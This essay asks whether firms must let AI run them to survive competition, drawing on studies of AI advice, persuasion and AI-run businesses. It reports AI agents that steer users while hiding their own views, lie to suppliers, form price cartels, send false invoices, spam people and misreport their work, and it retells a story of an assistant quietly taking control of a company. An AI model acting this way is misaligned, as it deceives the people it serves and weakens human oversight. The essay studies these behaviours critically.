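A firm would learn more from advice that goes against the adviser's interests. A system that has sometimes recommended narrower powers for itself, or a competitor's product, is less likely to be seeking control. This evidence is limited, because a capable misaligned system could make small concessions to earn trust for later.

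The board can also ask for the opposite case, which current models are good at providing. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions, on topics ranging from student debt to software choices and how far to trust AI. Each model first had to pick a side. When asked for the best argument for one side, every model argued at close to full strength, whether or not it had picked that side. But when a user mentioned leaning one way and asked for help thinking the question through, the models drifted towards their own choice. They criticised the user's view one-sidedly in 46% of replies if they had picked the other side, and in 16% if they agreed with the user. In 85% of critical replies, the model did not mention that it had a view of its own.

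So a director who asks the system what the firm should do may get its opinion presented as analysis. Asking separately for the strongest case for and against would work better. For three models with publicly available weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), Pradhan and colleagues could also read the model's choice from its internal activity. For one of the models, they identified the choice 88% of the time on policy questions, compared with 53% for guessing. A pump maker can't do this itself, though its AI supplier might be able to. A preference on one question is also much easier to detect than a long-term aim.

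### One adviser for many competitors

The problem changes if the pump maker's rivals use the same AI model for advice. The argument below is an inference from the coordination game, and nobody seems to have tested it on real firms.

Suppose each of ten pump makers should adopt AI management only if it expects more than half its rivals to do so. Without advice, each expects about 40% to adopt, so they all hold back. If one AI model advises all ten and tells each board that 60% of its rivals will adopt, every board adopts. If it had told them 10%, they would all have held back. In both cases the industry moves in the direction the model predicted, so the model could choose the outcome without its forecast appearing wrong. The directors would see that it had been right about the trend and trust it more the next time.

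An honest adviser would have the same difficulty, because none of its forecasts would be neutral. If a board asked what its rivals would do, the most accurate answer, which few boards would expect, would be that it depends on what the adviser tells those rivals.

This only works if firms' decisions depend on their expectations, and if the firms hear roughly the same thing and act on it. Romasanta and colleagues' results suggest that firms might hear similar advice, since the models in their study advised very different companies in similar ways. At present, though, that advice would favour keeping people in charge.

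Pradhan and colleagues worry that people who rely on one assistant will gradually move towards its opinions. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because the six models behaved so differently. On public policy, three mostly argued for whatever the user already believed, one argued for its own view, and two reached no verdict in nearly nine out of ten replies. Boards that used one of the first three would get arguments for what they already believed, so a sceptical industry would stay sceptical. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) adds that AI advice can make decisions more varied in some settings, by giving people information and options they wouldn't otherwise have had.

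Firms could discover a common adviser's influence by comparing the advice they received, or a trade body could ask the model the same question on behalf of several imaginary companies. Detection would be harder if the model tailored its forecast to each client's confidential data, because an outsider couldn't reproduce the answer.

### How a good record earns trust

Over two years, the pump maker's system has produced about a hundred weekly order forecasts, and managers have compared each one with the orders that came in. A hundred good forecasts are solid evidence about the next one. The firm can't check a plan to close a plant in the same way, because it makes that decision once, the results take years to arrive, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The directors will probably still judge the plan by the forecasts, because they have little other evidence.

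That is partly reasonable, because a system that couldn't forecast orders would probably plan badly. But the board can learn almost nothing about a system's aims from good forecasts. A system that aimed for the largest possible order book would make the same weekly forecasts as one that served the owners. The two would act differently only when growth and profit conflicted, and the board is now thinking of handing over decisions of that kind.

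Using AI also seems to change how much people trust it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, 2025), 200 people wrote plans for events and could ask an AI system for advice. Those who asked became more confident in the AI, while those who declined became more confident in themselves. Participants chose whether to ask, so the advice may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a management team that consults its system every day could come to trust it more simply through habit.

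This can happen to experienced managers too. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia, consulted either ChatGPT or their peers, and then forecast again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. The evidence is limited because the experiment covered only one company's share price, and optimists would have been more accurate if the price had gone up more. Still, the experiment suggests that directors should discuss a proposal with each other before they ask the system about it.

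*A Friendly Face*, a 2023 short story by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, imagines where this kind of trust could lead. A company called MegaAI builds an assistant, Friendlyface, that passes every test. The safety team warns that a system with hidden aims would pass them too, and asks for more time. Then the managers hear rumours of a rival product, and a free assistant becomes popular. The managers, rather than the AI, make a simple version of the competition argument, saying that people will be safer with Friendlyface than with the alternatives. They give the safety team four weeks to prove that the system is deceptive, and release it when the team can't.

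Friendlyface is a huge success, and MegaAI's own executives come to depend on it. Every morning the finance chief reads the emails it has written for her and says "send", sometimes without knowing who the recipient is. When she complains that the executives have stopped thinking for themselves, the chief executive tells her to look at the revenue. A year after the launch, the board members are figureheads who receive suggestions that read like orders, and the finance chief has left to find a job where she can make decisions. Friendlyface never has to make a speech asking the board for power, because its advice keeps working. The story is meant as an illustration rather than a prediction, and it assumes that no effective regulation arrives in time.

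### How well AI persuades people

If an AI adviser had to argue its case, it would probably be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on 6,923 people that compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how many points the human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how many more points AI moved it.

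| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

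AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A briefing with forty figures might therefore convince a board largely because it has so many. The directors could ask for the five that matter most and check each one.

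AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later. A board that can wait might find the proposal less compelling by the time it votes. But if it votes straight away, the authority it grants will remain even if its enthusiasm fades, and an adviser that reports every quarter can repeat the argument.

Open persuasion worked much better than hidden persuasion in one experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they instructed some of the chatbots to argue quietly against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero,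 although there was a slight shift on a broader measure of opinion. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

The hidden version failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four users in ten never saw the argument. The rest saw only a sentence or two in a conversation about something else. Even so, users found the persuasive chatbot more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

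### From voters to directors

In a boardroom, the system would not face the hidden chatbot's main obstacle, because competition is already on the agenda and the directors have asked for its opinion. The open conversation is therefore the closer comparison, but the results carry over only in part. Participants in these experiments talked to a stranger about issues on which changing their minds cost them at most a pound. The pump maker's directors have weeks to decide, and their own money and reputations depend on the answer. They can consult lawyers, auditors and rival advisers, and an executive whose job would disappear has good reason to look for flaws in the argument.

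Some differences would help the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship, and the directors have worked with their system for two years. The board's other advice may also be less independent than it looks. If the finance department and the outside lawyers prepare their papers with the same AI model, the board could mistake one model's output for agreement among three separate sources.

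The closest experiment to a board questioning its adviser is a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, described in Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. The employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. GPT-4 argued harder the more they challenged its recommendation, even when it was wrong. It first produced more statistics in support. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but it kept to its original conclusion.

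Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might defend an analysis against a sceptical professor too. Those are fair points, and the study can't show how current models would respond. But the researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI systems to criticise the first one's output, and this advice doesn't depend on the model. The pump maker would do well to get its second system from a different developer, since two copies of one model would probably make the same mistakes.

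## How well AI manages a business

The competition argument fails if AI doesn't manage firms better than people do, however persuasive the adviser is. Suppose the pump maker could answer a tender in one day instead of nine if AI drafted every bid and a manager still signed it. Removing the signature to match its rivals' four hours would save only about twenty more hours. Those twenty hours are the only savings that count in favour of AI management, because the firm could get the rest with a manager still approving bids.

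The same correction applies to the threshold model, in which a firm that held out while its rivals adopted lost 25% of its value. If 20 of those points come from not using AI at all, a firm that uses AI but keeps human approval loses only 5 points. Giving up approval would lose it 15 points through weaker control, so it should keep approval whatever its rivals do.

Trials of AI-run businesses mostly measure how much an AI system earns when it works alone. They help show which parts of management AI can already do, but they rarely include human managers for comparison.

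### Pricing and stock

The longest series of results comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by letting them run businesses. In its first simulation, AI agents ran a vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that two of the models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops of irrelevant messages. The models rarely recovered from these errors.

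Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder test, in which an agent starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in one simulated year. It looks for suppliers online, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge, deliveries arrive late, and reliable suppliers go out of business. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, $15,515, and the best score had been rising by about $822 a month. Grok models went from $35 to $10,537 within four versions, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). These figures exclude the cost of running the models, which was $810 per simulated year for Astra and $104 for the nearly as successful GPT-6 Sol.

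The designers estimate that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in the year, so the leading model made about a quarter of that amount. The leaderboard has no human entry, and a vending machine is a very small business.

Real customers have been harder to handle than simulated ones. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money in its first phase. When an employee offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days.

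For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better research tools and let it see what each item had cost. The shop then rarely had a losing week. Anthropic still considered it far from robust, partly because staff could talk Claudius into bad deals. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing a similar machine got it to give away its entire stock.

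### Coordinating the work

In the second phase, Claudius also got an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests for lenient treatment of customers. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved these requests about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects the shop became profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

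A checklist helped more. Anthropic required Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic. A separate agent that designed and ordered custom clothing also did well, apparently because its job didn't overlap with Claudius's. Simple instructions also helped the teams of agents in *Worse Together*.

Coordination in an ordinary firm also includes a lot of desk work, such as preparing reports and following up on other people's tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Work below that standard can still save an employee time, but somebody has to check it.

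### Whole businesses with real money

Starting a company is a harder test than running a shop. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs gave three of the strongest public models five companies each to start, with $1,000 per company. The models had to think of a business, build a website, advertise and sell to real customers. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). After 77 hours, all 15 companies had lost money.

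| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports losses ranging from $18, for a company that sold nothing, to $503, for a printer of same-day funeral programmes that made two sales. These figures exclude computing costs. Astra came first because it spent almost nothing. It had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, which 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), citing Andon Labs, attributes more to pessimism than to data.

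Most human founders would also lose money in their first three days, so the losses alone don't show that AI is worse. Conversion rates are a better comparison. Claude turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, while human-run sites typically convert about 4%. Andon Labs concluded that frontier models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close.

Agents with fewer rules behaved much worse. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. One sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time. In an earlier Bottleneck Labs test, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took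 over an existing phone app. After 24 hours the app had five more users and no new revenue.

A few AI-run businesses have lasted longer. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco and gave an AI agent, Luna, $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports. Luna chose the products and set the prices. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, and it soon placed large unnecessary orders, including one for candles (Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Five months after opening, the shop was still losing money.

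A café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona, had a busier start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers only the café's first two weeks, when many of the customers may have come because they were curious about an AI-run café.

### Suppliers and rivals

Because a bank balance doesn't show how a model earned the money, Andon Labs also reads the models' emails, notes and reasoning. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or made the number up on purpose. The balances below come from runs in which each model worked alone.

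| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

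Some of the lies were profitable. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soft drink when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price.

In the competitive version of the test, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. In one game, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks for $1.50 when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

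Hendrycks argued that competition would favour agents that break rules without getting caught. Results from the Claude models give this some support. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, and Opus 5.5 stopped forming cartels and earned less than Opus 5. But the earnings come from solo runs, where there were no other agents to collude with, so giving up cartels can't explain Opus 5.5's drop. The model with the highest score never lied. Skill seems to matter more than dishonesty so far, at least in a simulation with no police or competition authority.

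Honesty can differ even between models from the same developer. Unlike Astra, GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, and it was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen do so. Results from a simulated vending business can't be used to predict how often an agent would cheat in a real one, but a board that envies a rival's results should still ask which model the rival uses.

### Hiring, conflict and responsibility

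AI agents can carry out the steps of hiring. When the Stockholm café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026). Nobody compared its choices with a human manager's, so it is unknown whether it chose better people.

At Andon Market, Luna hired staff but muddled their schedules. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done in the shop, watched employees and, because of a system error, tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan. This source is an entry in a database of AI incidents, and its summary is AI-generated. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop lost money but had contented employees.

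Luna's hardest personnel case came in August 2026, when it recommended dismissing an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but forgot it until somebody reminded it. Luna gave the employee repeated warnings before recommending dismissal. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). People therefore kept the final say, despite headlines about the first worker fired by an AI.

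Responsibility for mistakes has stayed with people in the other trials too. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Cash apologised and cancelled. If it had signed, Anthropic would have dealt with the consequences, because an AI system has no money or licence of its own to lose. Bottleneck Labs had to void its agent's invoices. Astra was much more cautious and refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its companies, which makes it difficult to open accounts.

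### Strategy

Strategy is much harder to test than stock control, because a firm makes few strategic decisions and can't replay them. In 2024 Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had GPT-4o run a simulated car company against students and bank executives. The model beat them on most measures, but the simulated board fired it sooner because it coped badly with sudden shocks. Models have changed so much since then that the result is mainly of historical interest. Economists have also worked out in theory what an AI strategist might add.

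*AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) starts from the economist Eric Van den Steen's definition of strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". A strategist settles a few important decisions and announces them so that others can fit their own decisions around them. In Gans's model, each decision has a choice that would be right on its own, and the firm earns extra for each pair of decisions that fit together. Nobody knows the right choices for certain, and managers with the same information can still disagree about them.

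A simplified example with invented numbers shows where the value comes from. The pump maker must choose between custom and standard pumps, and between small batches and long production runs. Each right choice is worth 10, and a matching pair (custom pumps in small batches, or standard pumps in long runs) is worth another 15. The head of sales is 60% sure that custom pumps are right, while the head of production is 60% sure that long runs are right.

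- If both follow their own view, the firm can expect 6 + 6 = 12, because the choices clash.
- If a strategist announces custom pumps and production switches to small batches, the firm can expect 6 + 4 + 15 = 25. The strategist has added 13 without knowing anything that the head of sales didn't know.
- If the strategist has better data, which show that standard pumps are 80% likely to be right, it should announce those instead. The firm can then expect 8 + 6 + 15 = 29, compared with 21 for custom pumps.

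An AI could therefore be valuable because it analyses better or because it coordinates better. But an announcement only helps if people believe it. In the first version of the example, the head of production should switch to small batches only if there is more than about a 57% chance that sales will really go custom. A chief executive with the power to fix the product range can remove the doubt, which is why formal control is useful to a strategist whom not everyone already believes.

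Gans assumes that AI is better than people where data are plentiful and worse in new or ambiguous situations. If so, an AI needs the least formal authority where its analysis is best, because managers will tend to agree with it. Authority adds most where managers disagree with the AI, which is more likely in the judgement calls that Gans assumes people handle better. He also thinks an AI might coordinate well if its reasoning is transparent, and might make more credible commitments about output. In the theory of strategic delegation, owners sought that credibility from managers with distorted incentives.

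On this account, the pump maker could get most of the benefit of an AI strategist while its managers keep the right to decide, though managers who followed the AI's every announcement would still lose effective control. This conclusion depends on Gans's picture of AI's strengths, which he calls a caricature. If AI also became better at judgement calls, and managers still distrusted it on them, the firm would have a reason under the model to grant it authority.

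*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, examines what would happen if every firm in an industry left its strategy to its own AI agent. Each agent forecasts the earnings of possible business models, of which there may be trillions, and picks the one with the best forecast. It then updates its beliefs based on what that model earned, but never sees what the models it didn't pick would have earned.

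The agents experiment at first, but each stops once it expects to lose more from further experiments than it would gain. The industry then settles into what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent follows the strategy that is best according to its forecasts. Those forecasts are almost perfect for the strategy it follows, but they may be wrong about everything else, and any errors will remain because the agent no longer experiments.

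Suppose the pump maker's agent expects to earn 10 a year by selling pumps and 8 by leasing them, but leasing would actually earn 14. The agent sells pumps and earns 10, as it predicted. The directors trust it more each year as its record of accurate predictions grows, but it never tries leasing. The paper calls this lock-in. Firms can still do well under lock-in, because they have good reason not to copy each other and may all earn high profits from different strategies, so an industry run by AI needn't turn into a price war.

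People can restart the search by adding a business model that the catalogue lacks, such as charging utilities for each litre pumped, which gives the agent something new to test. But if the firm is doing well and its forecasts keep coming true, managers may see the disruption as a needless risk, so they become less likely to intervene as the AI performs better.

The paper's assumptions favour AI in most respects, but it assumes that people can notice what is missing from the catalogue and that the agents can't. It also doesn't test whether AI-run firms would beat firms run by people, who can get stuck in the same way. It does give a hesitant board a reason to doubt that refusing to let AI run the firm must ruin it. A firm whose managers still try odd ideas could be the one that discovers leasing, though it could also lose a lot of money on bad ideas.

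### What removing approval adds

None of these trials ran the same AI system both with and without human approval, so none measured the benefit of letting the AI act without approval. They contain some indirect evidence, most of which favours keeping a person involved. Project Vend's shop stopped losing money while Claudius still had to check with a human before every purchase. Two AI agents let the onion contract through, and an employee stopped it.

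The 15 start-ups suggest that independence has both benefits and drawbacks. Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent of the three models and completed tasks that the others passed to a person. It also twice entered invented birth dates on forms, promised customers things it didn't have and lost the most money. Astra filed 21 requests for human help and lost the least, but it turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too literally. A manager who was allowed to answer a quick question might have saved those sales. Each model had only five companies, and advertising differed greatly among them, so the ranking doesn't establish how valuable independence is.

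A firm can estimate whether approval is worth keeping for its own decisions by comparing the losses it prevents with its cost in staff time and delay. Suppose that checking a bid costs the pump maker $200, and that one bid in 200 contains a $100,000 error. The check then saves an average of $500 per bid and is worth having. If the AI improves until only one bid in 1,000 contains such an error, the check saves $100 per bid and the firm does better without it. A firm that sends out a hundred bids a year would need many years to tell those two error rates apart.

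Human approval is easier to justify for larger decisions. The board might spend $20,000 worth of its time reviewing a plan to close a plant, but a mistake could cost millions, and a week's delay hardly matters. The case for removing approval is therefore strongest for small, frequent and urgent decisions, such as the price of a spare part, and weakest for strategy and senior appointments, which an AI would need to control to run the company.

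In July 2026, Skyfall AI, a start-up whose founders had earlier sold an AI company to Microsoft, announced that it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and give its AI control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations all at once. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that people's only tasks will be to sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes. Skyfall aims to double the business's revenue within six months and has promised to publish its failures too. The six months will end in January 2027 at the earliest.

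An established business with past accounts would be a fairer test than a three-day start-up. But revenue is a poor target, because an AI can double it by spending heavily on advertising or by selling below cost, as Claudius did with its metal cubes. If the AI succeeded, it would also be unclear whether the gain came from its work or from the absence of a human manager.

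## Whether markets ruin the firms that hold back

Even if AI could run the pump maker better than its managers do, the board would need to hurry only if the market would ruin the firm before the firm could catch up. Competition removes weak firms, but it has usually taken longer than the eighteen months in the briefing.

### How competition removes weak firms

A better-run rival tends to hurt a firm first by lowering prices. Suppose the pump maker sells a pump for $10,000. Materials, wages and energy cost $7,500 per pump. Loans and buildings, which it must pay for even if it makes nothing, add $2,000. An AI-managed rival then forces the price down to $9,200. The pump maker now loses $300 on every pump, but each sale still brings in $1,700 more than the materials, wages and energy cost. Closing the factory at once would therefore lose more than keeping it open, unless the price fell below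 $7,500. The firm can go on like this for years, until a major machine wears out and no bank will lend it the money for a new one.

The owners may act before the bank does. If they think the firm would be worth more under other managers, they can sell it to a rival, which could soon install its own AI system. So directors who refuse AI management can't be sure the firm will stay under human management. But a family that prefers to run its company without AI can turn down such offers as long as the company pays its bills.

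Large productivity differences between firms persist despite competitive pressure. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reviewed research on why some businesses get more out of their inputs than others. On average, within a narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th. A tenth of the plants are even less productive than that and still operate. In China and India, the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles averages more than five.

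Productivity gaps between plants also last. A plant keeps roughly 60% to 80% of its lead or lag from one year to the next. If those rates compound, between a fifth and a half of the gap remains after three years, so a weak plant that stays open tends to catch up partway. Still, Syverson found that more productive businesses were more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry. The competition argument is right about which firms are in danger, but those firms may fail slowly or not at all.

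Management is only part of what separates strong firms from weak ones. Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives Differences in Management?*, surveyed 32,000 American manufacturing plants and found that management practices accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, about as much as research and development and twice as much as information technology. About 40% of the variation in practices was between plants of the same company. If companies often fail to spread their best methods across their own plants, rivals probably don't copy those methods very quickly either.

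### Why AI might spread faster than electricity did

A major new technology can take decades to separate winners from losers. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) recounts the economist Paul David's history of electric power in factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. An owner who waited through the first twenty years probably lost little, and could then copy layouts that others had paid to develop.

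AI has some features that could shorten the delay. The consultancy BCG, which sells advice on becoming an "AI-first" company, lists several in a 2025 article about firms run entirely by AI agents. Such a firm could copy an agent whenever it needed another, whereas a manufacturer has to train each new plant manager. The cost of using AI models has been falling about tenfold a year. And a new firm would have nothing to reorganise, because it could start without staff, offices or old routines.

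Copying also helps the firms that wait, since the pump maker can probably buy a rival's AI manager for less next year. Waiting would hurt a firm more if AI managers improved mainly by learning inside one company. BCG expects agents to learn from every customer they deal with. If so, a firm that started two years late would lack two years of lessons. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so each may have to learn by its own trial and error. That would slow every firm down, but it would also prevent a latecomer from catching up just by buying an AI manager.

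New firms may be a bigger threat than old rivals. *AI is moving fast. Can companies keep up?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that new customer sign-ups at the payments company Stripe rose 50% in a year. The median business that joined in 2026 also took in 50% more revenue than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. These figures don't show how much of the growth AI caused. A start-up would still need a factory to make industrial pumps. BCG expects firms without human staff to appear first in software, algorithmic trading and digital marketing, which would give a pump maker more time than an advertising agency.

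### How many firms use AI, and what they have gained

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mainly because they count different firms and different kinds of use. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts figures from a US Census Bureau survey. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares these with figures from the consultancy McKinsey and the payments company Ramp. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

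| Who counted | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | The firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | The firm, one of those whose spending Ramp can see, paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | An executive says that the firm actively uses AI | 69% |
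| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | A respondent says that the organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

The Census Bureau surveys firms of every size, and small ones use AI less. Using the bureau's data, Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by early October 2026, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. McKinsey's respondents work for much bigger organisations, more than a third of which have revenue above $1 billion. Ramp's figure could be too low for its own customers, because it misses free tools and AI features built into other software, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes.

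The official share of American firms using AI was 17.3% in November 2025. If it keeps rising at the same pace, it will reach half by about the end of 2029. That would be much faster than the spread of electricity, although using AI is much easier than gaining from it. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because the Bureau had asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. The next figures may not be comparable either, because since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

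None of these sources measures how many firms have adopted AI management. The closest evidence is in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper about the winter of 2025–26. Of the firms that used AI, 45% used it in strategy and business development. That is about 8% of all American firms, but the category could include anything from summarising market reports to choosing a product range. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks, and 57% used it in three business functions or fewer. So if the pump maker's rivals have adopted AI management, they are very unusual.

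Firms that use AI have mostly gained little from it so far. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. A firm that missed that entire gain would fall behind by a tiny fraction of the existing productivity gap between strong and weak plants. In the McKinsey survey, according to Estrada, about 37% of respondents said AI had added to their organisation's earnings, and most of those said the gain was small. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 95.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau last winter that AI had not changed their headcount, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

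Some firms could have gained much more than these averages, and the executives were mostly describing weaker models than firms can buy today. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found that firms using AI more broadly did better commercially. That might be because of the AI, or because firms that are doing well have more money to spend on it.

A better test of the premise would follow similar firms for several years and compare how many adopters and non-adopters closed. The surveys can't do this, because closed firms don't answer them. They do suggest that rapid ruin is unlikely at present. Three-quarters of American firms report no recent use of AI and are still in business, and rivals whose AI hasn't made them more productive can't use it to undercut other firms. No one yet knows how much refusing AI management would hurt a firm, since hardly any firm has adopted it.

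### The case that firms will keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, think that AI will change the economy as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades and with people in charge. They separate four stages: researchers invent a method, developers turn it into a product, people start to use it, and organisations and laws change to suit it. A breakthrough speeds up only the first stage. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that giving hundreds of millions of people access to a capability doesn't mean they use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

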